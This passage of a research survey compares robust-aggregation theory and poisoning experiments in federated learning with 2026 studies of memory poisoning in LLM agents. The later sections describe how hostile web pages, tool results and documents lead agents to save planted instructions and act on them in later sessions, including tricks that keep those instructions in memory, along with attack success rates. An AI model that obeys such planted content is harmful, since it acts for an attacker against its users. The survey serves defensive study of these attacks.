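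The same group later extended the result, in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), to networks with no server, in which each agent combines its model with its neighbours' models. They distinguish the share of poisoned agents in the whole network from the largest share around any one honest agent. Suppose only 5 of 100 agents are poisoned, but three of them are among one honest agent's five neighbours. Half of the six models that agent combines, counting its own, are then poisoned, and the trimmed mean's error bound becomes infinite. The error of a suitably weighted average does not depend on the shape of the network. Agents that work for one team probably read the same pages and exchange most of their lessons with each other, so a team may have a high share of bad contributors even when the company's share is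 low.

### A little of every client's data

Farhadkhani and colleagues then let the attacker corrupt the honest clients' data as well. Each client holds m records, and the attacker may replace any b of them, in addition to corrupting all the records of f clients. The error is now of the order of

(f/n) · (ζ²/μ) + (b/m) · (σ²/μ),

where σ² is a limit on how much the gradients vary from one sound record to another within a single client's data. They prove both that no algorithm does better in the worst case and that one algorithm does this well. The target has also changed in a way that matters for honest relays. The loss is an average over sound records only, so a model that fits the attacker's records no longer counts as a good one.

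The number of clients appears only in the first term, so adding clients does not reduce the second. To see why, suppose a client has 50 records, 49 of which are 0 and one of which is 7, and the attacker has replaced one record. If the attacker planted the 7, the right answer is 0. If the attacker planted one of the 0s, the right answer is about 0.14, the average of the remaining 48 zeros and the 7. Any answer is off by at least 0.07 in one of the two cases. Now suppose a thousand clients hold copies of the same 50 records. The copies contain no new information, so the server is no better off than with one client. The lower bound assumes this arrangement, in which all the clients share one dataset.

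In the algorithm that reaches the bound, each honest client trims its own data before the server trims anything. The client computes a gradient for every record and sends the trimmed mean of these gradients, leaving out b values at each end. The server then applies a trimmed mean across clients. After long training, the error is at most

(1/μ) · (λ′σ² + 3λλ′σ² + 3λζ²),

where λ is the trimmed mean's κ from the (f, κ) criterion, and λ′ = (6b/(m − 2b)) · (1 + b/(m − 2b)) is its counterpart for the records within a client. With no wholly poisoned clients and one bad record in 50, λ is 0 and λ′ is about 0.13. The limit is then 0.13σ²/μ, whether there are ten clients or ten million.

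The guarantee has conditions that a fleet of agents may not meet. Each client has to trim its own records, which an ordinary federated-learning client does not do. Without trimming, one record with an extreme gradient can move a client's update as far as the attacker wants, and if this happens at every client, the server has no sound updates left to compare. Each client also needs to know in advance a limit on b that is below half of m.

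The theorems cover only untargeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to raise the average loss. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave targeted attacks, which make a model fail on particular inputs, to future work. The edited troubleshooting page is a targeted attack. An agent that turns off the certificate check when an install fails, and otherwise works normally, performs almost as well on average as a sound agent.

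### Five per cent of the sources or five per cent of each source

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) compares the two kinds of corruption in a simpler problem. A company wants to use data from millions of phones to learn how often people mean each possible word when they make a given typing mistake. Each phone supplies k samples, too few to give the answer alone. An attacker controls a fraction ε of the phones and can make them report anything. Every other phone draws its samples from a distribution within η of the true one.

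The distances need some care. Qiao and Valiant measure η by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They measure the final error by ℓ1 distance, which adds up the differences over all outcomes and is always twice the total variation. With these conventions, no algorithm can reliably achieve an error below

2η + ε/√(2k),

even with an unlimited number of phones. One of their algorithms achieves an error of the order of η + ε/√k, which is the same apart from constants.

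When k = 100, if an attacker controls 5% of the phones and the others are perfect (ε = 0.05, η = 0), the floor is 0.05/√200, or about 0.0035. If the attacker controls no phone but has shifted the data on every phone by 5% (ε = 0, η = 0.05), the floor is 0.10, which is 28 times higher. In total variation, the two floors are about 0.0018 and 0.05.

The larger floor is easy to see with two outcomes. If the true share of some answer is 45% and the attacker adds five percentage points at every phone, every phone shows 50%. The same happens if the true share is 55% and the attacker removes five points, so no number of phones can reveal which case is real. The best estimate, 50%, is off by five points for each of the two outcomes, for a total error of 0.10.

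The floor is smaller because samples are grouped by phone. With 100 samples of a fifty-fifty outcome, the share an honest phone measures is typically off by about five percentage points. A malicious phone can shift its result by about that much without being noticed, but a much larger shift would stand out. If 5% of the phones each push by five points in the same direction, the overall average moves by only a quarter of a point. Larger samples narrow the range of honest error, so the attacker can move the average even less.

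*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives an even simpler case, in which one of three large sources is malicious and averaging the two that agree best gives a good estimate. The method relies on most sources being clean, or nearly so, and an attacker who corrupts a little of each source leaves no clean ones to compare.

The algorithm behind the η + ε/√k bound is proven to work only for ε below 1/900, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Jain and Orlitsky found a fast algorithm with a proof for up to 40% bad sources and a slightly weaker bound. The constants in that proof are large, so for 5% bad sources with 100 samples each, it guarantees an error of at most about 0.87, when the largest possible ℓ1 distance is 2. In simulations the algorithm did far better and came close to a method that was given the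 list of bad sources. As with robust aggregation, no method works once half the sources are bad. For that case, Qiao and Valiant mention returning a short list of candidate answers or using a small amount of verified data.

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that, for the same fraction of corrupted records, wholly poisoned clients do more harm in practice than partly poisoned ones, while Qiao and Valiant find a much higher error floor when every source is partly poisoned. This apparent disagreement comes from how much honest participants vary in each setting.

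| | 5% of sources wholly bad | 5% of the data bad in every source |
|---|---|---|
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, order of the error | 0.05 · ζ²/μ | 0.05 · σ²/μ |
| Qiao and Valiant, lowest possible error with k = 100 | 0.0035 | 0.10 |
| Where the bad data can hide | In the differences between honest sources | In the variation within each source |

In the practical settings that Farhadkhani and colleagues have in mind, clients differ greatly, so ζ is larger than σ and the first column is worse. The phones in the example are alike, so ζ = 0, and the formula from Farhadkhani and colleagues gives no lasting error from wholly poisoned clients, leaving only the second term. In both results, concentrated corruption is worse when honest participants differ greatly, and spread-out corruption is worse when they are alike.

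Heterogeneity among agents probably varies by topic. Agents working on unrelated projects write very different lessons, so a few malicious contributors could hide among them. Agents dealing with the same failed install should agree closely, so a few odd contributors would be noticeable, but a page that misled all of them slightly would not be. The comparison also assumes that corrupting a record takes the attacker the same effort in both cases. If 100 agents read 50 pages each, 2% of the reading is 100 page views, which an attacker could corrupt by controlling two agents or by editing one page that every agent reads.

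### Targeted attacks with honest-looking records

*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) does cover targeted attacks. In its (k, p)-poisoning model, the attacker picks k of the m parties that supply training data. Each time one of these parties supplies a record, the attacker may draw it from a different distribution within total variation distance p of the honest one. (Here k and m count parties, whereas above they counted samples and records.) With p = 1, the attacker fully controls k parties. With k = m, every party is mostly honest but slightly poisoned.

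The quantity q = p · k/m is roughly the attacker's share of all the data. For any test case chosen in advance, e is the probability that training without an attack would produce a model that gets it wrong. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that an attacker can raise this probability to almost e^(1−q), whatever the training method, provided that the records fully determine the final model. If e is 10% and q is 5%, the new probability is about 11.2%. This figure is the same whether the attacker fully controls 5% of the parties or shifts the data of every party by 5%.

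The attack uses rejection sampling. When the attacker gets to supply a record, it draws one from the honest distribution and simulates the rest of the training. If the simulated model gets the chosen case wrong, the attacker submits the record. Otherwise it draws again. Every submitted record could have come from an honest party. If the honest data has no label errors, the submitted records are also correctly labeled, so a filter that removes false records would remove none of them. In a lesson store, the equivalent would be true lessons that an attacker has selected to give a misleading impression.

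The guaranteed gain is small, especially for errors that are rare to begin with. The attacker must also be able to sample from the honest data and pick records one by one during training. Someone who edits a web page once cannot do this, but can put a plain falsehood on the page, which this attacker never does. So the theorem gives a minimum for the harm that one kind of careful attacker can cause, but no maximum for the harm from an edited page.

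### Performance on new data

Farhadkhani and colleagues found Byzantine and poisoned clients equivalent in their effect on how well training minimises the honest clients' loss. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found that the two differ in their effect on generalisation, which is how well performance on the training data carries over to new data. They ask how much the final model's loss can change if one honest record changes. A model that depends heavily on single records has probably learned chance features of its training data.

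With f poisoned clients, this sensitivity rises by on the order of f/(n − f). With f Byzantine clients, it rises by at least the order of √(f/(n − 2f)) when f is at least a third of n. With 100 clients, these expressions equal 0.67 and 1.41 if 40 clients are bad, and 0.96 and 4.95 if 49 are. The results hold for convex losses and an aggregation rule that averages the n − f updates most consistent with one another. When f is below a third of n, nobody has proved that the gap is more than a constant factor, but Byzantine attacks still did more damage in simulations with 15 clients.

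Unlike poisoned clients, Byzantine clients can send updates that no dataset would produce, and they can watch the other clients' updates and react. In the proof, their updates jump to an extreme value as soon as one honest record differs. A poisoned client's dataset is fixed before training starts, and the loss function limits the size of its gradients.

Even so, a robust rule with poisoned clients is less stable than a plain average. Suppose three clients, one of them poisoned, send 0, −1 and 0.99, and the rule averages the two closest values, 0 and 0.99, to get about 0.5. If one changed record moves the first client's value to −0.02, the closest pair becomes −0.02 and −1, and the output drops to about −0.5. The same change would move the plain average by less than 0.01.

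Honest relays follow the procedure, as poisoned clients do, but it is uncertain whether they would have the milder rate. An attacker can edit a page again after seeing which lessons reach the store, so the poison need not be fixed in advance, and no loss function limits a lesson's content. Boudou and colleagues leave the case where every client's data is partly poisoned to future work. They recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a client show that its update follows from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. The proofs would hold every client to the milder rate but, like remote attestation, would not detect a bad dataset.

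### How many agents count as corrupted

Applying the theorem on partly poisoned data to a fleet of agents requires values for f, the number of agents whose contribution is wholly bad, and b, the number of bad records among what each of the other agents has read. Suppose attackers have poisoned 2% of the pages on the topics that a fleet works on, and each agent reads 50 pages, chosen independently. The probability that an agent avoids every poisoned page is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so 64% of the agents read at least one. If one exposure in five leads the agent to write a bad lesson, each page read carries a risk of 0.4%, and 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or 18%, of the agents write at least one bad lesson. These numbers are illustrative, and experiments on single agents are needed to measure how often agents actually store what a bad page tells them.

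| Pages read per agent | Agents that met a poisoned page | Agents that wrote a bad lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 4% |
| 50 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 33% |
| 200 | 98% | 55% |

Both columns rise as the agents read more pages. f passes half the fleet after 35 pages per agent if it counts exposed agents, and after 173 if it counts agents that have written a bad lesson. The usual theorems treat f as fixed, which is reasonable when f is the number of clients an attacker controls. Here a company could start with a low corrupted share and lose its guarantee within weeks, without any new attack.

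The share of bad pages in each agent's reading stays near 2% however long the agents read, so the theorem on partly poisoned data looks like the better fit. Suppose each agent allows for three bad pages in its 50. On average, about two agents in 100 will have read more than three, and we can count these in f. With f = 2, n = 100, b = 3 and m = 50, both corrupted shares are far below one half, so the theorem applies if the agents combine what they read in the way it requires.

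These proofs probably do not carry over to agents that summarize what they read. A federated-learning client averages over its records, so one record in 50 has a weight of 1/50 in its update, or none if the client trims it away. An agent that reads 50 pages about a failed install may write a single sentence, and it may take that sentence from the one page that offers a quick fix. If 49 pages discuss clock settings and expired certificates and the poisoned page says to turn off the check, the agent's summary can be "turn off the check", which gives the poisoned page a weight of one. In the theorem's terms, the agent is then a client with wholly poisoned data rather than one bad record in 50, so it counts toward f instead of the second term of the bound. This is an inference from the conditions of the theorems, since none of these proofs deals with written summaries.

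A summary could also reduce the damage. An agent that records only advice it has found on at least two separate pages does something close to trimming. In the example, 64% of agents would read at least one poisoned page, but only 26% would read two or more, and those pages would also have to give the same advice. The protection depends on the pages being independent, and an attacker who can edit one page may well be able to copy its text to others.

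The calculation so far assumed that agents choose their pages independently. Suppose 100 agents vote on whether some advice is sound, and each is wrong with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the probability that more than half are wrong is about five in a trillion. If all 100 rely on one page, which an attacker has poisoned with probability 0.2, they are either all right or all wrong, so the majority is wrong with probability 0.2 however many agents vote.

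| Separate pages behind the 100 agents | Agents per page | Probability that most agents are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | about 5 in a trillion |
| 20 | 5 | 0.06% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 20% |

Each agent is wrong 20% of the time in every row, so a company that tested its agents one at a time would see no difference between the rows. The average number of wrong agents is 20 in every row, and a company that knew this might set f = 40 to leave a wide margin. More than 40 agents would be wrong about once in a million votes with independent errors, but about 3% of the time with ten pages. With one page, all 100 agents are wrong in one case out of five, and no value of f below half the number of agents covers that.

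## Federated-learning experiments in which clients obey and their data is poisoned

The harm from poisoned data depends on how many clients hold it and how much of each client's data is poisoned. Much of the disagreement among researchers comes from the values they choose for the two in their experiments.

### Hacked household devices and an honest gateway

The closest precedent for an honest relay is a system for detecting hacked household devices, such as cameras and smart plugs, which Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues (2018) describe in *DÏoT*. The clients are security gateways, Wi-Fi routers that each see all the device traffic in one home. For each type of device, a gateway trains a small neural network to predict the next packet from the previous 20. A central service averages the networks from many homes and sends the result back. A packet counts as anomalous if the model gave it less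 than a 1% chance, and the gateway raises an alarm when more than half of the packets in a window of 250 are anomalous. The system detected 95.6% of attacks by Mirai, malware that takes over household devices, and raised no false alarms during a week in real homes.

The design assumes that nobody has hacked the gateway, and the 2018 paper suggests remote attestation as a way to check. The design also assumes that devices are clean when they leave the factory, so the first training data is good. Nguyen and colleagues recognized that a device hacked later could send traffic meant to corrupt the retraining. They noted that a gateway can filter outliers from its own data before it trains. This defence depends on an honest gateway, because a hacked one can skip the filter.

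Two years later, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, attacked this design without compromising a gateway. A hacked camera mixes a little malware traffic into its normal traffic. The gateway trains on all of it as the camera's normal behaviour and sends in an honest update. After a few rounds, the averaged model accepts the malware traffic as normal, so the alarm also fails in homes that the attacker never reached. The gateway acts like an honest agent that relays a poisoned web page, except that its poisoned input is network traffic.

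The malicious traffic first has to get past the alarm that is already running, which goes off only when half the packets look strange. The 2020 paper measures the amount of malicious traffic as a poisoned data rate, the number of malicious packets divided by the number of ordinary ones. In windows of traffic from five types of device, the rate could reach about 37% on average before the alarm went off.

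The attacker also needs enough gateways. In a test with 100 gateways and traffic from a weather station, a poisoning rate of 35% at 20 of them made the final model accept all the malware traffic. The attack was just as successful whenever more than 5% of the gateways had a hacked device behind them. The model still recognised all ordinary traffic, so its users would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

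Nguyen and colleagues then added defences at the server, with hacked devices behind 25 of the 100 gateways. The first defence sorts the clients' models into two groups by how far apart they are and discards the smaller group. It caught the poisoned models when the poisoning rate was 30% but missed them at 20%, and after three rounds the global model accepted all the malware traffic. The second defence clips large updates and adds random noise. At poisoning rates of 20% or more, the attack still succeeded completely after four rounds, even with the most noise they tried, which cut the model's accuracy on ordinary traffic to 94.2%. Nguyen and colleagues suggested better filtering at the gateway, more sensitive alarms and new server-side rules, but did not test these.

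This is strong evidence that server-side defences can miss honest clients with poisoned data, but weaker evidence about a single edited web page. The attacker needed a poisoned data rate somewhere above 10% to succeed fully against the grouping defence, whereas one page among 50 is 2% of an agent's reading. However, an agent that condenses its reading into one sentence may give that page far more weight than 2%. The attacker also had to hack a separate device in each home, and the 2020 paper assumes that fewer than half of the gateways are affected because hacking devices takes considerable effort.

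The original design can also mistake an attack for a firmware update, a weakness that matters for shared sources. An update can change how a device behaves and set off false alarms everywhere at once, so if many gateways report the same type of device within a short time, the central service can cancel the alarms and retrain the model on the new behaviour. In the 2018 paper, Nguyen and colleagues noted that a sudden outbreak of malware would look the same, and proposed that a human expert could confirm each cancellation. Matching reports from many honest gateways are good evidence of a common cause, but that cause could be an update or an attack.

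For poisoned intrusion detection, *WeiDetect* (2025) proposes a defence based on the Weibull distribution, which statisticians often use to model extreme values. *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* again studies malicious participants, rather than outsiders who feed bad data to honest ones.

### Populations in which attackers are rare

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers had been testing attacks that no one could carry out in practice. Leading attacks assumed control of up to 25% of the clients. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which had about a billion installations, that would have meant 250 million phones. Drawing on surveys and discussions among practitioners, the paper put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who can only poison data, and 0.01% for one who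 breaks into devices and alters their updates.

The study simulated federated learning at a larger scale than earlier work on such attacks, with 34,000 clients for handwritten characters, 5,000 for shopping records and 1,000 for photographs. Only 25 or 50 clients took part in each round. In the data-poisoning attacks, the compromised clients followed the training procedure on mislabeled examples. Each could have 20,000 or more of these, which favored the attacker, since an ordinary client had only a few dozen examples.

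Shejwalkar and colleagues found that with 0.1% of clients compromised and a plain average at the server, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on photographs and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. For handwritten characters, their paper reports a loss of two points in one place and about five in another. With robust aggregation, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings, even with 1% of clients compromised. Simple clipping worked about as well as the trimmed mean or MultiKrum, and it did better than the trimmed mean on handwritten characters with 10% of clients compromised. Limiting how many examples each client may use was also an effective defence against poisoned data.

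The plain average withstands poisoning mainly because the server samples few clients. If 34 of 34,000 clients are compromised and the server picks 50 each round, about 95% of rounds include no compromised client, and training has time to recover. If 60% of the clients had learned from one bad source, an average round would include 30 of them, and virtually no round would be without them.

Whether the result applies to honest relays therefore depends on why the share is 0.1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues base their argument on cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, pay for access to an existing network of hacked devices, or build a new one. The attacker then has to avoid anti-malware software and may have to pay engineers to keep up with app changes. Anyone with such a network could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. Someone able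 to control a tenth of the clients, such as an insider at the app's maker, could probably control the server too.

This argument is convincing for malicious clients, but every step assumes that each additional client takes the attacker more money or effort. Someone who edits a troubleshooting page does not have to buy phones or evade anti-malware software, and needs no more money or effort when another agent reads the page. The 0.1% limit therefore has no obvious counterpart for this kind of attack.

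One experiment by Shejwalkar and colleagues has honest clients. It covers cross-silo learning, in which the clients are institutions such as banks and hospitals that each train on data from many users. The researchers thought it unrealistic that an attacker would control a bank's training software for months, so they let some of the users submit poisoned data instead. They spread the compromised users evenly across the institutions in one version and concentrated them in a few institutions in the other. The poisoning had no effect in either version, even when the clients' updates were combined with a plain average. Each compromised user could submit up to 100 times as much data as an ordinary one, so 0.1% of users could supply about 9% of the records.

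The even version is the closest match in their work to one page that many honest agents read, but the attack was untargeted. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues say that flipping labels can plant a backdoor even in systems with the best defences of the time. A backdoor is a fault that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The same label flipping had no effect on overall accuracy, even in undefended systems. The edited troubleshooting page is closer to a backdoor than to an untargeted attack, so the reassuring result doesn't cover the relevant kind of attack.

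### What a malicious client costs

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, estimated what fake and compromised clients cost an attacker. They assumed that control of a hacked device, such as a traffic camera, costs $1, and that one such device in 100 runs the app the attacker wants to poison. A fake client, which has no real data, therefore costs $1, while a compromised client with real data costs $100 because the attacker has to buy control of 100 devices to find one that runs the app. They also tested a hybrid, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and uses the synthetic images to craft updates for many fake clients.

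The table shows their results for classifying photographs. There were 1,000 clients before any fake ones joined, and malicious clients made up 10% of the total. The last three columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Rule at the server | Accuracy without attack | 112 fake clients, $112 | 5 compromised and 106 fake, $500 | 100 compromised, $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 76.1% | 27.0 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
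| Clipping | 78.9% | 26.3 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 83.7% | 39.8 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| MultiKrum | 83.4% | 1.3 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

The hybrid attack does nearly as much damage as the fully compromised one at a twentieth of the cost. MultiKrum stops fake clients created without knowledge of the real data, but an attacker with a few real samples can defeat it. Losses also vary with the task, and on handwritten characters the median loses only 2.5 points when 10% of clients are fake. Mozaffari and colleagues left out the plain average because a single malicious client can ruin it.

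All of these clients send updates designed to do harm, so the losses are weak evidence about honest clients with bad data. The prices are more useful for this comparison. At $100 each, 600 real clients in a population of 1,000 would cost $60,000, and even fake ones would cost $1 each, whereas the cost of editing a page doesn't depend on how many agents read it.

### When the plain average does better

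Peng and colleagues ran experiments with obedient clients. Their proof that the plain average can beat robust rules needs the limit A on how far a poisoned client's gradient can be from the honest average. Such a limit is natural when only labels are wrong. In softmax regression, a standard classifier, the gradient for one example is its features (such as each pixel's brightness) multiplied by one number per class. That number is the probability the model gives the class, minus 1 if the label names that class. It is between −1 and 1 for any label, so a false label cannot push the gradient past a limit set by the features. For K classes and nonnegative features, Peng and colleagues prove that A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest of the clients' average feature vectors. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they measured how far poisoned gradients were from the honest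 average while training some and found that the distance stayed bounded.

In the main tests, one of ten clients had each digit label b changed to 9 − b. The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network on handwritten digits. The last column gives the highest accuracy among three other robust rules, and the best rule differs from row to row.

| How much clients' data differ | Labels flipped at the poisoned client | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Best other robust rule |
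|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | All | 94.2% | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| A good deal | All | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.5% |
| Extremely | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 91.6% |
| Extremely | One in five | 94.4% | 77.9% | 91.7% |
| Extremely | All | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% |

The plain average does best in the three rows where the clients' data differ extremely. When the data are alike, the choice hardly matters. In the second row, the plain average does much worse than LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels that groups the clients' gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned. The paper's full title limits the finding to label poisoning and heterogeneous data, and the second row shows that the plain average can do worse even when the data are quite heterogeneous.

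The third row has no poisoned labels, yet the trimmed mean still scores more than 14 points below the plain average. When clients differ extremely, each holds examples of only a few digits. If only one client has sevens, its values on the parameters for sevens are outliers, and trimming probably discards them. A lesson store could have the same problem if only one agent has worked with some rare tool, since its lesson would also look like an outlier.

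Peng and colleagues repeated the tests with two and three poisoned clients out of ten. The plain average still generally did best when the clients' data differed most, and every method did worse as the number of poisoned clients rose. Peng and colleagues did not test a small amount of poison spread across all the clients. Like Shejwalkar and colleagues, they measured overall accuracy rather than errors on inputs the attacker chose.

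### Whether Byzantine defences are excessive

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider elaborate robust rules unnecessary in practice because realistic attackers control so few clients. Peng and colleagues consider these rules too conservative for wrong labels, and worse than plain averaging when honest clients differ enough. Farhadkhani and colleagues, however, prove that a Byzantine defence loses at most a constant factor in the worst case, which is a reason to choose the stronger protection.

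These positions are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Peng and colleagues object that the theorem puts no limit on how extreme the poisoned data can be. They also criticise Shejwalkar and colleagues for considering only tiny shares of poisoned clients and for offering no theory. But a defence that is optimal against the worst attack can still reduce performance when there is no attack, as the 14 lost points show, and a theorem about worst-case error does not measure that loss. A company whose agents do very different work would have reason to worry about this.

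For an edited page, the decisive assumption is the number of affected clients.

| Experiment | Share of clients affected | What keeps it there | Would an edited page respect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, many small clients | 0.1% as the realistic limit | The cost of each device | No, one edit can reach any number of readers |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, institutions | Up to all of them, through a few users each | The cost of each user | Yes, if the page is a small part of what each agent reads |
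| Mozaffari and colleagues | 5% to 30% | $1 or $100 per client | No, for the same reason as in the first row |
| Peng and colleagues | 10% to 30% | The design of the test | Only if few agents read the page |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2020 | 20% or 25% in the main tests, always below half | The effort of hacking a device in each home | Only if fewer than half of the agents read it |

The test with institutions comes closest to the reach of a popular page, but it measured only overall accuracy. The attack on the gateways was targeted, but the hacked devices were connected to a minority of them. None of the five settings has one source sending a little poison to most of the clients to cause a specific behaviour.

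The gateway experiment would be easy to adapt by poisoning all 100 gateways at a rate of 5%. This comes to the same total as a rate of 20% at 25 gateways, assuming that each gateway sees the same amount of ordinary traffic. The 5% rate would be far below the level that sets off the alarm, and the server would have no clean models to compare with the poisoned ones. It is uncertain whether the model would learn to accept the malware traffic from so little of it at each gateway. But the system treats a packet as anomalous only when the model gives it a probability below 1%, so a few per cent in every gateway's training data might be enough.

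## Experiments on single agents that store what they read

Malicious clients in federated-learning experiments hold poisoned data from the start, but an agent that reads a hostile page may ignore it. The exposure calculation above used an assumed rate of one bad lesson for every five readings. In 2026 several groups measured this rate by giving a single agent a harmless task that involved hostile content, then examining its memory and later behaviour.

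*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides the attack into three steps. Writing succeeds if the agent's long-term memory keeps information that serves the attacker's aim, even if reworded. Retrieval succeeds if a later query brings that entry back. Utilisation succeeds if the entry then changes what the agent does, such as its answer or its choice of tool. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, the whole attack would succeed about 34% of the time. Researchers use "attack success rate" for different parts of this process, so a rate of 67% in two papers may reflect very different levels of danger.

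### Two agents with different writing habits

Dash and colleagues, who identified the four channels into memory described earlier, built a benchmark called MPBench to test them. Each of its 3,240 cases combines a harmless task, such as handling email or files, with one hostile text. After the session, a language model checks the agent's memory for the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a second session, the user asks something related, and a language model judges whether the agent's response follows the instruction. Dash and colleagues ran MPBench on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "acts later" is the share of cases in which the agent followed the instruction, out of those in which the instruction was written to memory.

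| What the hostile text contains | OpenClaw writes it | OpenClaw acts later | HERMES writes it | HERMES acts later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| A command that waits for the user to agree to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| A claim repeated until the agent's summary keeps it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A false statement presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
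| An invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A task whose steps become a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Multiplying the rates for the two steps for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES has a looser policy on what to save, and it begins to condense its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that hostile text easily reaches. It also loads its saved memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw consults its memory only when it calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve more aggressively are more exploitable, and that the habits that expose an agent also help it with long tasks. The conclusion is plausible, but it is based on two agents that differ in all these respects at once. The averages also depend on the mix of attacks. The benchmark *MemForm*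 (2026) reports an average of 69% for one model over five kinds of interference, but cautions against reading it as a risk estimate because the five assume different kinds of access.

The false statement most closely matches the edited troubleshooting page. The exposure calculation assumed a writing rate of one in five, under which 18% of agents would hold a bad lesson after 50 pages. With the writing rates for the false statement, the figure would be 8% for OpenClaw agents and 48% for HERMES agents.

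Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt injection detectors. The best caught 84% of the attacks that contained a recognisable pattern but only 42.5% of those that did not. Adapting that detector to memory poisoning did not help.

In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the benchmark placed the hostile text in a labelled block beside the user's request and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. An agent that fetches a page itself may get no such warning, so rates in real use could be higher.

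### A web page read during a harmless task

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, February 2026) studies an attacker who can only publish web content. Its opening example is an office agent that searches the web for troubleshooting steps and saves a note on what worked, which is nearly the same as the edited-page case. In the experiments, agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash or GLM-4.7-Flash first did tasks that led them to the attacker's page, then did 20 unrelated tasks. The success rate is the share of those 20 tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's command. This rate reflects every step of the attack except coming across the page, which the experiment guaranteed.

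Some of the agents had a sliding-window memory, which keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest. An ordinary hidden command disappears once newer text fills the window. The hidden command in this attack also instructed the agent to return to the page before each later action, so the agent kept rereading the command and it stayed in the window.

Other agents kept a database and retrieved the entries closest in meaning to the current task. A command planted during a shopping task would not normally be retrieved during a flight booking, so the attack surrounded it with sentences on many common subjects. After 300 rounds of exposure, the database held about 240 copies of the command, compared with about 100 for ordinary attacks. About 23 of every 50 entries retrieved were malicious. Few real agents would read the same hostile page 300 times, so these figures describe an extreme case.

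The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, but only 3% to 15% of the time when it first reflected on the history or refined it into experience. Yang, He and colleagues do not accept reflection or refinement as a defence, because an agent that does keep the command may turn it into a permanent rule.

Other experiments found that rewriting helps against planted instructions. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents stored the hostile text in 98% of tests on average and acted on it later in 60%. Every agent stored it every time except the two that transform content before saving it. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten models and found that poisoned memory moved 55% to 67% of their responses toward the attacker's target. Memory systems that kept records intact were the most vulnerable, and those that split records into separate facts were more robust.

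How the text reaches the agent also affects whether the agent stores it. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* tests OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with three models each. The agent saved the rule hidden in the user's document, as described earlier, in 74% of trials on OpenClaw and 67% on Claude Code. These rates were 99% and 91% for plain text, 67% and 62% for PDFs, and 55% and 48% for images. The paper explains that the agent has to open PDFs and images with a tool, and so is more likely to treat their content as untrusted. An agent that finds a web page by itself also receives it through a tool, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to honest relays.

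In new sessions, the agents followed the rule in 56% of trials on OpenClaw and 82% on Claude Code. The second figure is higher than the rate at which Claude Code saved the rule to memory, so these trials evidently began with the rule already there. In one of the four test scenarios, the researchers added a reminder not to save rules from outside sources without the user's consent and not to disclose information because of a stored rule. The rate of saving from PDFs and images fell below 7%, but the rate from plain text fell only to 67% on OpenClaw and 84% on Claude Code. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder made almost no difference, and both agents still followed the rule 97% of the time.

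### One poisoned tool result and the tasks that follow

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), released in November, followed the poison for longer. It joined tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack into 155 series. In the first session of each series, the attacker adds one text to one tool result and does nothing more. The agent then carries on with ordinary tasks, starting each with a clean context plus whatever its memory system retrieves.

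The table covers the 93 series that stay within one field, all run with GPT-5.6 Luna. The first two columns of figures, and the first number in each cell of the other columns, are for a plain hostile text. The number after "tuned" is for a text that another language model had improved over several rounds of practice.

| Memory system | Series in which memory stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried out the attacker's aim | Series with at least one such task |
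|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21%, tuned 44% | 46%, tuned 71% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20%, tuned 30% | 39%, tuned 67% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15%, tuned 46% | 17%, tuned 51% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8%, tuned 21% | 15%, tuned 40% |
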